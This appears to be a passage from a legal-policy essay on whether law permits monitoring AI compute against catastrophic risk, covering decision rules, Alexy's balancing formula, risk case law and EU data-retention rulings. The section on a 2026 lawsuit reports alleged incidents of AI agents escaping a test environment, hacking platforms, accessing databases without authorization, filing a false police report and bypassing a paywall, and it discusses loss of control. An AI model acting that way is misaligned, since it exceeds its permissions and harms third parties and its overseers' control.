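- The decision-maker cares little about what could be gained beyond the outcome that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that one can hardly accept.
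- The threat is realistic.

Gardiner added the condition that the threat be realistic. This reintroduces probability because, as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already made a rough judgment about how likely it is. Even so, according to Hopster, scholars who disagree about much else in the precautionary principle accept that it covers only realistic possibilities.

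Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, appear to require less evidence. They argue that states have an international duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI because experts generally agree that this risk is not zero. But hardly any risk is exactly zero, so a duty that required nothing more would extend to even the most far-fetched threats. Their argument is stronger when they point out that many experts consider the chance non-trivial.

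The condition about gains is harder to apply in practice. Gardiner thinks that action on climate change meets it, because the world economy could manage the cost. Sunstein disagrees, since very strict limits on emissions would raise energy prices and push people into poverty. He makes the same objection about AI, arguing that a government that eliminated every worst case would also give up extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

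Sunstein (2020) gives maximin only limited support. In *Maximin*, he calls it generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, and in two of the four situations where he finds it attractive, an expected-value calculation might recommend the same thing. He is wary partly because, in one of his examples, a society that spent heavily to eliminate a single catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for serious harms that had a 90 percent chance of happening.

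He nevertheless rejects the common complaint that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because that objection depends on probabilities being available. In his view, the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule does not mean giving up too much. He considers strong protective measures reasonable for AI, as well as for pandemics and climate change, when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

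Level 1 monitoring comes closest to meeting these conditions because it requires the least sacrifice, much less than level 3. Someone who accepted Sunstein's argument could therefore support identity reports without supporting inspections.

### The worst case of monitoring

The main objection to using maximin here is that monitoring has a worst case of its own. A later government could use monitoring records to harass political opponents, or use inspectors' access to take control of the most capable systems. If this helped entrench a dictatorship, the result could be as bad as the catastrophe that monitoring was meant to prevent, since some twentieth-century dictatorships killed more than ten million people. Maximin therefore forbids monitoring if lasting abuse is ranked as the worst outcome, but may require it if the AI catastrophe is ranked as worse. Sunstein argues more generally in *The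 Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid every option, including doing nothing.

Gardiner's condition that a threat be realistic should apply to both dangers. Lasting abuse is easier to imagine at level 3 than at level 1.

**Minimax regret** is another rule that needs no probabilities. For each situation that might arise, it compares what an option would cost with what the best option would have cost, and calls the difference regret. The decision-maker then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The losses in this table are invented, on a scale where an AI catastrophe without monitoring costs 100:

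| Option | Attack that monitoring can limit | No attack, powers abused | No attack, no abuse | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Level 1 | 40 | 10 | 1 | 40 | 30 |
| Level 3 | 10 | 60 | 5 | 60 | 60 |

If an attack came, level 3 would keep the loss to 10, so a country without monitoring would have a regret of 90. Level 1 is the best choice here under both maximin and minimax regret. But if abuse at level 3 caused a loss of 20 instead of 60, level 3 would be the best choice under both.

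Maximin and minimax regret favor different options when some attacks would succeed whatever the state did. Suppose such an attack causes a loss of 100 without monitoring, 101 with level 1 and 105 with level 3, because the burden of monitoring is added to the deaths. Maximin now favors no monitoring, since 100 is the lowest of the three worst losses. This case is realistic, because monitoring might cut the probability of a catastrophe by only a tenth. The catastrophe would then remain possible either way, and a rule that ignores probabilities would ignore the reduction. Minimax regret still favors level 1, because it disregards deaths that no option could have prevented. Oddly, though, adding another option can change how minimax regret ranks the existing ones.

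Other rules combine the best and worst cases. One rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives the worst case a weight between 0 and 1, and the best case the remainder. With a weight of one half, the original table gives losses of 50 for no monitoring, 20.5 for level 1 and 32.5 for level 3. The weight reflects how cautious the decision-maker wants to be, which no test of an AI system could determine.

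*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for guarding against the worst case. People may dislike acting on unknown probabilities, or they may care more about bad outcomes even when they know the odds. Better evidence about AI would weaken only the first reason.

### Alexy's weight formula

Courts seldom choose openly between these rules. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy offers an account of what they do at the balancing step instead. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, scores an interference with a right as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and uses the same scale for the harm that would follow if the state did not interfere. He sets out the comparison as a fraction:

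W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

For monitoring, the top line represents privacy and the bottom line the protection of life. I is the score for the interference or harm, and A is the abstract weight of each principle, its general importance apart from the facts of the case. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. It is 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. If W is more than 1, the right to privacy prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If W is less than 1, the measure is justified. If W is exactly 1, balancing does not settle the matter and the legislature may decide, so the measure stands.

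The reliability scores reflect what Alexy calls the epistemic law of balancing, under which the more heavily a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its factual premises must be. In his example, the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis although it found the legislature's factual assumptions only plausible. Even if the harm to public health scored 4, halving that score because the assumptions were only plausible would leave 2. Alexy infers that the court must have regarded the ban as at most a moderate interference with liberty, since a serious one would have outweighed the aim.

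Now score the threat to life from an AI catastrophe at 4, light monitoring at 1 and serious monitoring at 4. Assume that both principles have the same abstract weight, and that the interference with privacy is certain:

| Reliability of the case for monitoring | Threat's score | Light monitoring (1) | Serious monitoring (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false (1/4) | 1 | W = 1, tie | W = 4, disproportionate |
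| Plausible (1/2) | 2 | W = 1/2, justified | W = 2, disproportionate |
| Certain (1) | 4 | W = 1/4, justified | W = 1, tie |

Light monitoring starts at a tie and becomes justified as the evidence improves, while seriously intrusive monitoring can at best tie, and only when the evidence is certain. If level 1 is a light interference and level 3 a serious one, a plausible case is enough to justify level 1, but level 3 needs certainty even to tie, and deep uncertainty rules that certainty out.

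The table assumes that reliability covers the whole factual case for the measure, including whether monitoring would help. Convincing tests of a dangerous AI system would not raise the reliability score to 1 if nobody knew whether reports from cloud providers would stop its misuse. The table also assumes equal abstract weights, but these may differ. Alexy notes that the right to life has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom of action, and a government could argue that life also outweighs privacy. If life had an abstract weight of 4 and privacy 2, serious monitoring would be justified if the evidence were certain, and the two sides would tie if it were only plausible.

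Reliability also differs from probability, and Alexy's formula has no separate term for probability. Astronomers may know reliably that an asteroid has a one-in-a-billion chance of striking next year. Scoring that threat as 4 for harm times 1 for reliability would be absurd, so a court would have to lower the harm score, and the formula gives no rule for how far. Courts that openly weigh severity against probability directly face the question of how much a low probability should count.

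### Should severity have a ceiling?

On Alexy's basic scale, a danger to one person's life and a danger to ten million lives could both score 4. An economist would see this as an obvious flaw. A state that gave both dangers the same score would spend its money badly and ignore the main reason to worry about AI catastrophes, which is their size.

Alexy does allow a finer scale, which divides each of the three categories into three more and runs from 1 to 256. If an AI catastrophe scored 256 and level 3 monitoring sat at the bottom of the serious range, at 64, plausible evidence would be enough to justify the monitoring (128 against 64). Evidence that was merely not evidently false would produce a tie (64 against 64). The finer scale makes severity count for much more, but weak evidence can still reduce the total only by a factor of four. Alexy says the reliability scale could be refined too,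 but he does not work out how to match the two scales, and the outcome depends on how they are matched.

Alexy limits how finely the categories can be divided because judges have to justify their scores, and nobody could explain what "seriously slightly moderate" means. He treats the numbers as an illustration of legal argument rather than as measurements. *Una vez más* reports broad agreement on Alexy's two laws of balancing but criticizes the mathematical form he gives them.

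For a court that protects rights, the ceiling is a sensible safeguard. Suppose a threat to one life scored 4 and the score rose in proportion to the number of lives. A threat to ten million lives would score 40 million, and even at a reliability of 1/4 it would still weigh 10 million, against 4 for a serious intrusion. Every kind of monitoring would pass, whatever the quality of the evidence. The ceiling is as arbitrary as Weitzman's minimum level of consumption, but it applies equally to both sides and keeps the quality of the evidence relevant. A legislature deciding how much to spend on preventing catastrophes has no such reason to ignore the number of deaths.

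Alexy's reliability scale also has a weakness at its low end, because it never reaches zero. A claim that is not evidently false still gets a quarter of full weight. That is enough to produce a tie when the monitoring is light, and a tie lets the measure stand. A state could therefore impose level 1 monitoring on the basis of an untested claim of danger, although under *Pfizer* a purely hypothetical risk cannot support a precautionary measure.

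## Do courts accept weaker proof when the feared harm is greater?

Courts often accept a lower probability of harm when the harm would be very large. They are much less willing to accept weaker evidence that the danger exists. People who went to court to prevent the end of the world have lost partly for that reason.

The outcome also depends on who is suing. The government has to justify a restriction that a company challenges, as it would if a cloud provider challenged compute monitoring. But a citizen who sues to make the state restrict somebody else has to show the danger, and may lose even if the government could lawfully have acted on its own initiative. Most lawsuits about global catastrophes, including the recent ones about AI, have been of this second kind.

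### Discounting the evil by its improbability

In 1949 a New York jury convicted eleven leaders of the US Communist Party of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The prosecutors relied heavily on the Marxist books the party taught from, and did not accuse the leaders of planning an attack. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand asked "whether the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justified the limit on speech. This is an expected-value test, and unlike Alexy's formula it treats probability as a separate factor. Hand had used almost the same comparison in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been negligent.

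The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), and Chief Justice Vinson adopted Hand's test in an opinion that three other justices joined. Vinson reasoned that the government need not wait until a coup is about to begin. Nobody estimated how likely a coup was. Justice Douglas pointed out in dissent that the record contained no evidence of the Communist Party's strength in the United States, and he thought the party was negligible there. Because the overthrow of the government is so grave an evil, Hand's test would probably have supported the convictions even if a coup was very unlikely.

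The Court moved away from this approach in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which reversed a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction. Since then, a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The justices did not formally overrule *Dennis*, but a graver harm no longer compensates for a lack of imminence. *Brandenburg* protects speech, so it would not govern a duty to report chip-hours. It still gives reason to be wary of Hand's test, which had let the government imprison members of an unpopular party without showing that they could do what it feared.

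In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb because he feared nuclear war. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the bomb's basic design, largely from public sources and interviews. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes the resources of an industrial state, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He weighed the serious damage to press freedom if he wrongly banned the article against the possible annihilation of everyone if he wrongly allowed it.

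No appeals court ruled on this reasoning. After about six months a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article, so the injunction achieved very little. The case still fairly closely resembles the scenario in which an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon. The effects of a hydrogen bomb were well known, as are those of many biological weapons, and the question in both cases is how much the article or the AI system would help someone make one.

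### Lead and benzene

American judges have applied a sliding scale more openly to health regulation. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline, under a statute that let it control additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Additive makers argued that the agency had to prove that lead from cars was already harming people. Proving this was almost impossible, because people also absorb lead from food, water and old paint.

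In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court in Washington voted five to four to uphold the EPA's order to reduce lead in gasoline. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a small risk of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large risk of a small one. The agency could draw conclusions from incomplete studies and suspected relationships between facts, as long as its reasoning was rational.

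Wright limited this principle in a footnote. An earlier panel of the same court had allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to give only minimal attention to the worst kind of reactor accident because the probability was so low. So even a harm of "ultimate severity" could be too unlikely to matter. He did not say how unlikely it would have to be, and left that to the facts of each case.

The Supreme Court was stricter four years later, in the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia, but the evidence came mostly from workers exposed to far more than 10 parts per million. OSHA assumed that no level was safe and set the limit as low as industry could manage. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, held that the agency first had to show that the existing level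 more likely than not posed a "significant risk".

Stevens wrote that the agency could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and that it did not need certainty or an exact probability. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, but thought a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be significant. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

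These examples measure the risk to one person, so they are hard to apply to a catastrophe. Suppose an AI disaster that would kill ten million Americans has a yearly probability of one in 10,000. Over a working life of 45 years, each American's chance of dying in it is roughly one in 7,500, which falls between the two examples. If the yearly probability is one in 1,000, the individual risk rises to about one in 750. The test treats the disaster the same as an ordinary hazard that poses an equal individual risk to the staff of a single factory, although the disaster would kill far more people.

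Both rulings interpret statutes, so Congress can choose which approach applies. An agency would need less proof under a monitoring law that covered compute whose use "may endanger" the public than under one that required a finding of significant risk. An agency that relied on a vague older statute would have a weaker case, especially since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

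### Evidence about the past and judgments about the future

The British House of Lords, then the country's highest court, examined the standard of proof more closely in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001). The government wanted to deport a Pakistani imam it linked to a militant group active in Kashmir. A specialist tribunal had ruled for the imam because the government had not proved its allegations to a high degree of probability.

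The Lords ruled for the government. Lord Slynn held that the Home Secretary should prove specific past acts to the ordinary civil standard, but needed only a real possibility of harm to conclude that someone endangered national security. Lord Hoffmann added that nobody can prove a future risk as if it were a past event, and that judging such a risk involves considering its probability, the importance of the security interest and the consequences for the person deported.

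Hoffmann also explained why an unlikely claim needs better evidence. We would need more evidence to believe that an animal seen in Regent's Park was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian. The severity of an AI catastrophe is a reason to act at a lower probability, but because nothing like it has happened before, a court may want more persuasive evidence that it could happen at all.

The Lords deferred to the government in *Rehman* partly because British judges traditionally give ministers wide latitude on immigration and national security. They deferred less in 2004, in a case about foreign terrorism suspects held without trial at Belmarsh prison. All but one of the nine judges accepted or declined to reject the government's view that there was a public emergency, but a large majority still held that indefinite detention was disproportionate and discriminatory. A government could likewise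 persuade a court that AI is dangerous and still lose because its monitoring is too intrusive.

### The Kalkar reactor

German courts have dealt with potentially catastrophic technology mainly through the state's duty to protect life, which the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) derives from the Basic Law. The leading case concerned a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, designed to be cooled by liquid sodium and to produce more plutonium than it used. A farmer living nearby challenged the building permit, and an administrative court asked the BVerfG whether the Atomic Energy Act was a sufficient legal basis for the permit.

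Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act in August 1978. It held that a nuclear accident would be so serious that even a remote probability of one was enough to trigger the state's duty to protect. The act met this duty because it allowed a license only if the operator took the precautions required by the current state of science and technology. Those precautions had to exclude serious harm in practice.

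But the judges refused to demand absolute certainty. A legislature that had to rule out every danger would have to forbid most technology, because human knowledge is limited. The state could instead rely on estimates based on "practical reason". Any risk that remained beyond that point was a residual risk, which all citizens had to bear as the price of living in a technological society. (The builders finished the reactor in 1985, but it never went into operation. The site is now an amusement park.)

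### The Large Hadron Collider order

Thirty years after the Kalkar decision, a German woman living in Zurich asked the BVerfG to protect her from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European physics laboratory CERN was preparing to run. Some theories suggested that its collisions might create microscopic black holes. She feared that one might survive, grow and destroy the Earth, in the worst case within five years. She wanted Germany, one of CERN's twenty member states, to press for a limit on the collider's energy until experiments had disproved this danger.

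A three-judge chamber of the BVerfG refused to hear the complaint in *2 BvR 2502/08* (2010). Its order has less authority than the Kalkar judgment, but it contains the court's most explicit account of how the severity of a feared harm affects the proof required.

The chamber began by explaining that a court can find a breach of the duty to protect only if the state has done nothing or has taken measures that are wholly unsuitable or inadequate (paragraph 11). When reliable science is lacking, judges don't have to help an unproven theory prevail. But officials who base decisions on uncertain forecasts carry a greater responsibility, particularly in unexplored fields, and must collect as much information as they can to assess the risk rationally.

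Under paragraph 12, the greater the potential harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If many people could die or suffer serious injury, an early recognizable tendency toward that harm is in principle enough to require action. A scientific project can go ahead only if harm of "apocalyptic" proportions is practically excluded according to the state of science and technology.

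If reasonable doubts remain within the accepted premises of science, the state must make every effort to detect possible dangers early. If the harm would be catastrophic, and scientists are discussing or cannot fully rule out an intelligible way for it to happen, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is helping to create the risk, it must stop doing so. Hypothetical chains of events that do not raise reasonable doubt of this kind are residual risks, as in Kalkar.

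The reasoning up to this point seems to favor the woman, but paragraph 14 allows the state to accept residual risks for research if it has used the available sources of knowledge and had experts analyze the danger. Judges have no basis for replacing such a responsible assessment with their own. Under paragraph 15, anyone who claims that the state has neglected its duty must first show that there is a danger, and isolated warnings are not enough. Paragraph 16 explains that if the state had to disprove every public warning, officials could not tell the relevant ones from idle prophecies.

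Paragraph 20 is the most important passage on scientific disagreements. The government must consider all tenable scientific findings but need not follow every opinion. A purely theoretical minority view doesn't create an objective doubt just because the majority cannot falsify it. The chamber reasoned that otherwise nobody could carry out experiments in nuclear physics, where experts disagree all the time.

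According to the BVerfG, even the scientists who considered a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. Most physicists who had studied the question rejected the assumptions behind those models. They expected any tiny black hole to evaporate at once, and they also had an argument that did not depend on evaporation. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in the atmosphere throughout the Earth's history, and dense stars such as white dwarfs and neutron stars could not exist if microscopic black holes could destroy them. Parts of the woman's complaint relied on ideas that, by her own account, nobody had published or even outlined.

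She also argued that the size of the harm should be enough. The chamber answered that even the destruction of the Earth does not remove the need to show a plausible connection between the experiment and the harm. It distinguished Kalkar because nobody in that case doubted that radioactivity kills, and the only dispute was whether engineers could contain it.

The order is not entirely clear about when doubt becomes reasonable. It requires precautions against a danger that experts "cannot fully rule out", but may not require them against one that nobody has refuted. The two tests are compatible if the first applies only to claims that fit established science and that others can check. Even so, a court could decide a closer case either way, depending on which passage it emphasized.

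### The American collider suit

In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, two men sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the US government from supporting the collider, arguing mainly that federal agencies had not properly studied its environmental effects. The district court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. It found that the collider was not a "major federal action" under the relevant statute, because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project.

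An appeals court affirmed this in 2010 for lack of standing. To have standing in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The court held that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury. It added that even if the Earth were destroyed, a missing environmental report would not be the cause. The American judges therefore never examined the physics, though the German judges did so at least far enough to see who supported the warning.

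In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) considered what a judge should do if such a case got past these obstacles. The usual cost-benefit approach to injunctions fails because a large enough death toll outweighs every other cost. Expert witnesses are also hard to rely on, because particle physicists' careers depend on the experiments, and anyone who believes the warnings has an equally personal reason to want the experiments stopped. Arvidsson's (2023) thesis on the subject lists similar obstacles, including a shortage of disinterested experts.

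Johnson proposes that judges examine how the experts reached their conclusion instead of trying to settle the physics. They would ask whether the theory might be defective, whether the work might contain mistakes, and whether credulity, carelessness, bias or outside influence had affected the scientists. The argument for the collider's safety had changed within a decade. Physicists first argued that an accelerator could not make black holes, then that any black holes would evaporate, and finally that even stable ones would be harmless. A skeptical judge might see these changes as a sign of weak theory, although the last argument was the strongest.

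These questions suit AI rather well, and Johnson mentioned intelligent machines as a possible subject of a future case. A developer that declares its own model safe has a financial interest in that conclusion. A government that wants new powers has an interest too, so a court reviewing a monitoring law should ask the same questions about the evidence of danger.

### The suit to halt frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five leading developers from building more powerful AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the consumer group Public Citizen among the plaintiffs and names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and some of their affiliates as defendants. The plaintiffs also want to bar AI systems from independently directing research into more capable systems,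 according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

They rely on a California statute against unfair competition, which lets private parties seek a court order against unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they consider unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated cycles
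- trying to build AI that equals human intelligence or surpasses it ("superintelligence")
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to control

The claim about hacking is probably the easiest to support, because breaking into computers is already illegal. No general law forbids a company from developing superintelligence, so the plaintiffs' claim about superintelligence depends largely on arguing that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the health or property of the community.

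The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs cite several incidents as part of their evidence. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs also cite an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico and unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. In two other incidents, an AI model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and a model got around a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia.

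Most of the remaining evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might destroy humanity. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

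This evidence is uneven. The incidents show that AI systems have acted outside their developers' control, but none of those cited came close to causing mass death, and getting around a paywall is a minor offense. The executives' statements carry some weight because they conflict with the companies' interest in appearing safe. But the 25 percent figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement, and "really badly" may cover much more than extinction. Companies also list remote dangers in investor documents to protect themselves from later lawsuits. Some of the other quotations are more than ten years old.

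Lawyers had doubts about suits of this type before the nonprofits filed theirs. Law360 summed up their reaction as "not so fast" in the headline of *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) shows some of the difficulties. A lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii asked the United States District Court for the District of Hawaii to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted better safeguards. The court dismissed the complaint for lack of standing, with permission to amend most of it.

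The judge held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and noted how often the plaintiff had written that AI "could" or "may" cause harm. Most of the harms the plaintiff described were economic or cultural. He had not shown that they would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii, and his expertise did not give him a personal stake. The judge quoted a 2024 ruling in which a California court had told another group worried about AI that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting." An order against OpenAI would also have left its competitors free to offer similar products.

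The new suit avoids some of these problems because it is in a state court, where the federal rules on standing do not apply. The California statute still requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. In a medical association's 2023 suit against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss as long as the organization had not spent the money just to prepare for litigation.

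The plaintiffs would then have to persuade a judge to prevent a harm that has not yet happened, which courts sometimes do. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste site above an abandoned mine and remove the waste, without waiting for a leak or an explosion. Justice Ryan wrote separately that the more severe the possible harm, the less probable it need be to justify an order. But the majority found the harm highly probable after experts testified about that site. *The AI X-Risk Lawsuit Waiting to Happen*, a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, argues more generally that American judges are used to stopping behavior that resembles something that has already killed people, and that they would have to decide what AI resembles.

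A freeze on five American developers may be harder to defend than the claim of danger. Judges could respond to the hacking incidents by ordering better containment, which would be much less drastic. A freeze would also leave foreign developers free to continue.

No ruling or formal response had appeared by November 13, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that, in a related case, Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. By contrast, the plaintiffs in a suit described in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* allege that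 some of the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down.

### How AI differs from the collider

The German collider order would be a poor precedent for dismissing warnings about AI, because the BVerfG relied on an expert majority that excluded the danger. AI falls somewhere between the collider and the Kalkar reactor:

| | Kalkar reactor | Collider | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is there a hazard?** | Undisputed | Most experts said no | Lesser harms have occurred; catastrophe is disputed |
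| **Main reassurance** | Engineering safeguards | Cosmic rays and dense stars | Safety tests and safeguards, which can fail |
| **Main uncertainty** | Whether containment would hold | Whether a minority theory was right | Whether misuse or loss of control could reach catastrophic scale |

The most important difference is probably that AI risk has no natural comparison. Physicists could point to billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, but no earlier event shows what happens when people release systems more capable than any before them. Another difference is that some of the people issuing the warnings run the companies that build the technology, so a court could hardly call their warnings isolated.

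A court could also check more of the evidence about AI than it could in the collider case. The BVerfG objected to causal chains that nobody could test independently. Researchers can measure whether an AI system finds software flaws or gives a novice useful instructions for growing a pathogen. They find it harder to test whether a future system would permanently escape control, and some versions of that scenario may be as hard to refute as the stable black hole. A court that followed the collider order would therefore have to treat the AI scenarios separately. It might accept the danger of large cyberattacks based on tests and incidents, but find that a claim about extinction depended too much on theory.

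### When a company resists the state

A German court would not necessarily order the government to introduce compute monitoring, because the duty to protect leaves the choice of measures to the political branches. The complainant in the collider case lost partly because the government had assessed the risk responsibly. But the same deference would help a government that had assessed the evidence about AI and decided to act. The BVerfG's demand that officials detect catastrophic dangers early also fits monitoring better than a ban, since monitoring mainly gathers information.

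A company challenging the law would accept that the state has a duty to protect life but argue that it had chosen too intrusive a way of doing so. The sliding scale in the collider order does not settle that question, because limiting the collider's energy would not have required reading anyone's messages. German law has separate thresholds for surveillance, which depend on how concrete the danger is, and European human rights law separately addresses how far the duty to protect life can justify limits on other rights.

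American law has a similar gap. *Ethyl* gives Congress a good model for requiring identity and quantity reports, because under it a small chance of a very large harm can count as a danger, and the reports would place only a modest burden on most customers. It is a weaker basis for level 3 inspections, since the lead rules limited what refiners could sell but did not give the government access to anyone's private records. The Fourth Amendment would require a separate justification for that access, however serious the feared catastrophe.

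## Could an AI catastrophe count as a national security threat under EU data retention law?

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has considered surveillance against uncertain threats mainly in cases about phone and internet records. Since 2020 it has let governments order companies to keep these records on the whole population, but only to counter a serious threat to national security. A terrorist plot to make a pathogen with an AI system's help would probably qualify. An accident might not, and a general fear that AI could one day cause a disaster almost certainly would not.

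The cases concern communications data, so they apply to records of computing power only by analogy unless a court extends them. The CJEU has come closest to extending them under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), a state may not require hosting services to keep their users' personal data indiscriminately. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site, this includes cloud providers. But the GDPR protects people rather than companies, and most customers who rent thousands of chips are companies.

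### How the Court came to rank the aims of surveillance

In 2006, the EU required phone and internet companies to keep traffic and location data for at least six months. These data show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) struck down the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) because keeping everyone's data went beyond what was strictly necessary. In *Tele2* (2016), it held that fighting crime did not justify national laws that imposed the same general duty to retain data.

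Several governments replied that they needed the records for national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states. In October 2020, the CJEU ruled in *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others*, a group of cases from France and Belgium, that the EU's directive on electronic privacy applies whenever a state makes communications companies process data, whatever the purpose. A state's own activities fall outside the directive only if they place no duties on those companies. By the same logic, a government could not avoid EU law by calling a duty on cloud providers a security measure.

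The Court then ranked the aims that a state might pursue. The more serious the intrusion on privacy, the more important the aim has to be:

| Aim | What the state may make companies keep |
|---|---|
| National security | Everyone's traffic and location data, for a limited time, if the threat meets the Court's test |
| Serious crime and serious threats to public security | Traffic and location data for targeted people or places; everyone's internet (IP) addresses, for a limited time |
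| Ordinary crime | Everyone's civil identity; since 2024, also everyone's IP addresses, if companies keep them strictly apart from other data |

### The test for a national security threat

The Court set out its test in paragraphs 135 to 139 of *La Quadrature*. In paragraph 135, it defines national security as the interest in protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing "activities capable of seriously destabilising" a country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially those that directly threaten the population or the state, such as terrorism. In paragraph 136, the Court distinguishes such threats from the general risk of unrest, even serious unrest.

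Under paragraph 137, the government needs "sufficiently solid grounds" for believing that it faces a serious threat that is "shown to be genuine and present or foreseeable". If it has those grounds, it does not have to connect each phone user with the threat, because the threat justifies retaining every user's data.

Under paragraph 138, each order may last only as long as strictly necessary. The government may renew it if the threat continues, but each order must cover a foreseeable period and the retention may not become systematic. Paragraph 139 requires that a court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, be able to check that the threat exists and that the safeguards are in place.

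In April, the CJEU (2022) explained how concrete a national security threat must be. A man convicted of murder in Ireland had challenged the law under which police obtained his phone records. The Court rejected the European Commission's suggestion, made at the hearing, that particularly serious crime be treated like a threat to national security. It said in paragraph 62 that a national security threat presupposes that "sufficiently concrete circumstances have arisen", which distinguishes it from the "general and permanent risk" of serious disturbances or crimes. It also declined to create a category between national security and public security.

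Germany then tried to defend a milder law. According to eucrim's *CJEU*, a note in a European criminal law journal, companies would have kept connection data for ten weeks and location data for four. In September 2022, the CJEU held in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022) that this law was also incompatible with EU law, so a short storage period does not make up for the lack of a qualifying threat.

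### Attacks, accidents and loss of control

The Court's definition easily covers the use of AI to spread a disease or to shut down a country's hospitals and power grid. It fits a loss of control over an AI system less well, because there may be no attacker and nobody to punish.

A government could still make a good argument that loss of control counts. The Court said that national security *includes* preventing destabilizing activities, which suggests that the definition is not exhaustive. It described those activities by what they can do, without mentioning intent. Training and running a powerful AI system is an activity, even if nobody wants the result. It would also be strange for a law that protects the essential functions of the state to cover only their deliberate destruction.

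The argument against counting an AI accident as a national security threat is that the CJEU interprets exceptions to confidentiality strictly, and a definition that covered accidents would be hard to limit. Governments could also cite the risk of disasters at chemical plants, dams or virus laboratories as a reason to keep everyone's phone records. An accident that did not count as a national security threat could still be a serious threat to public security, but in that case the state may collect traffic and location data only in a targeted way.

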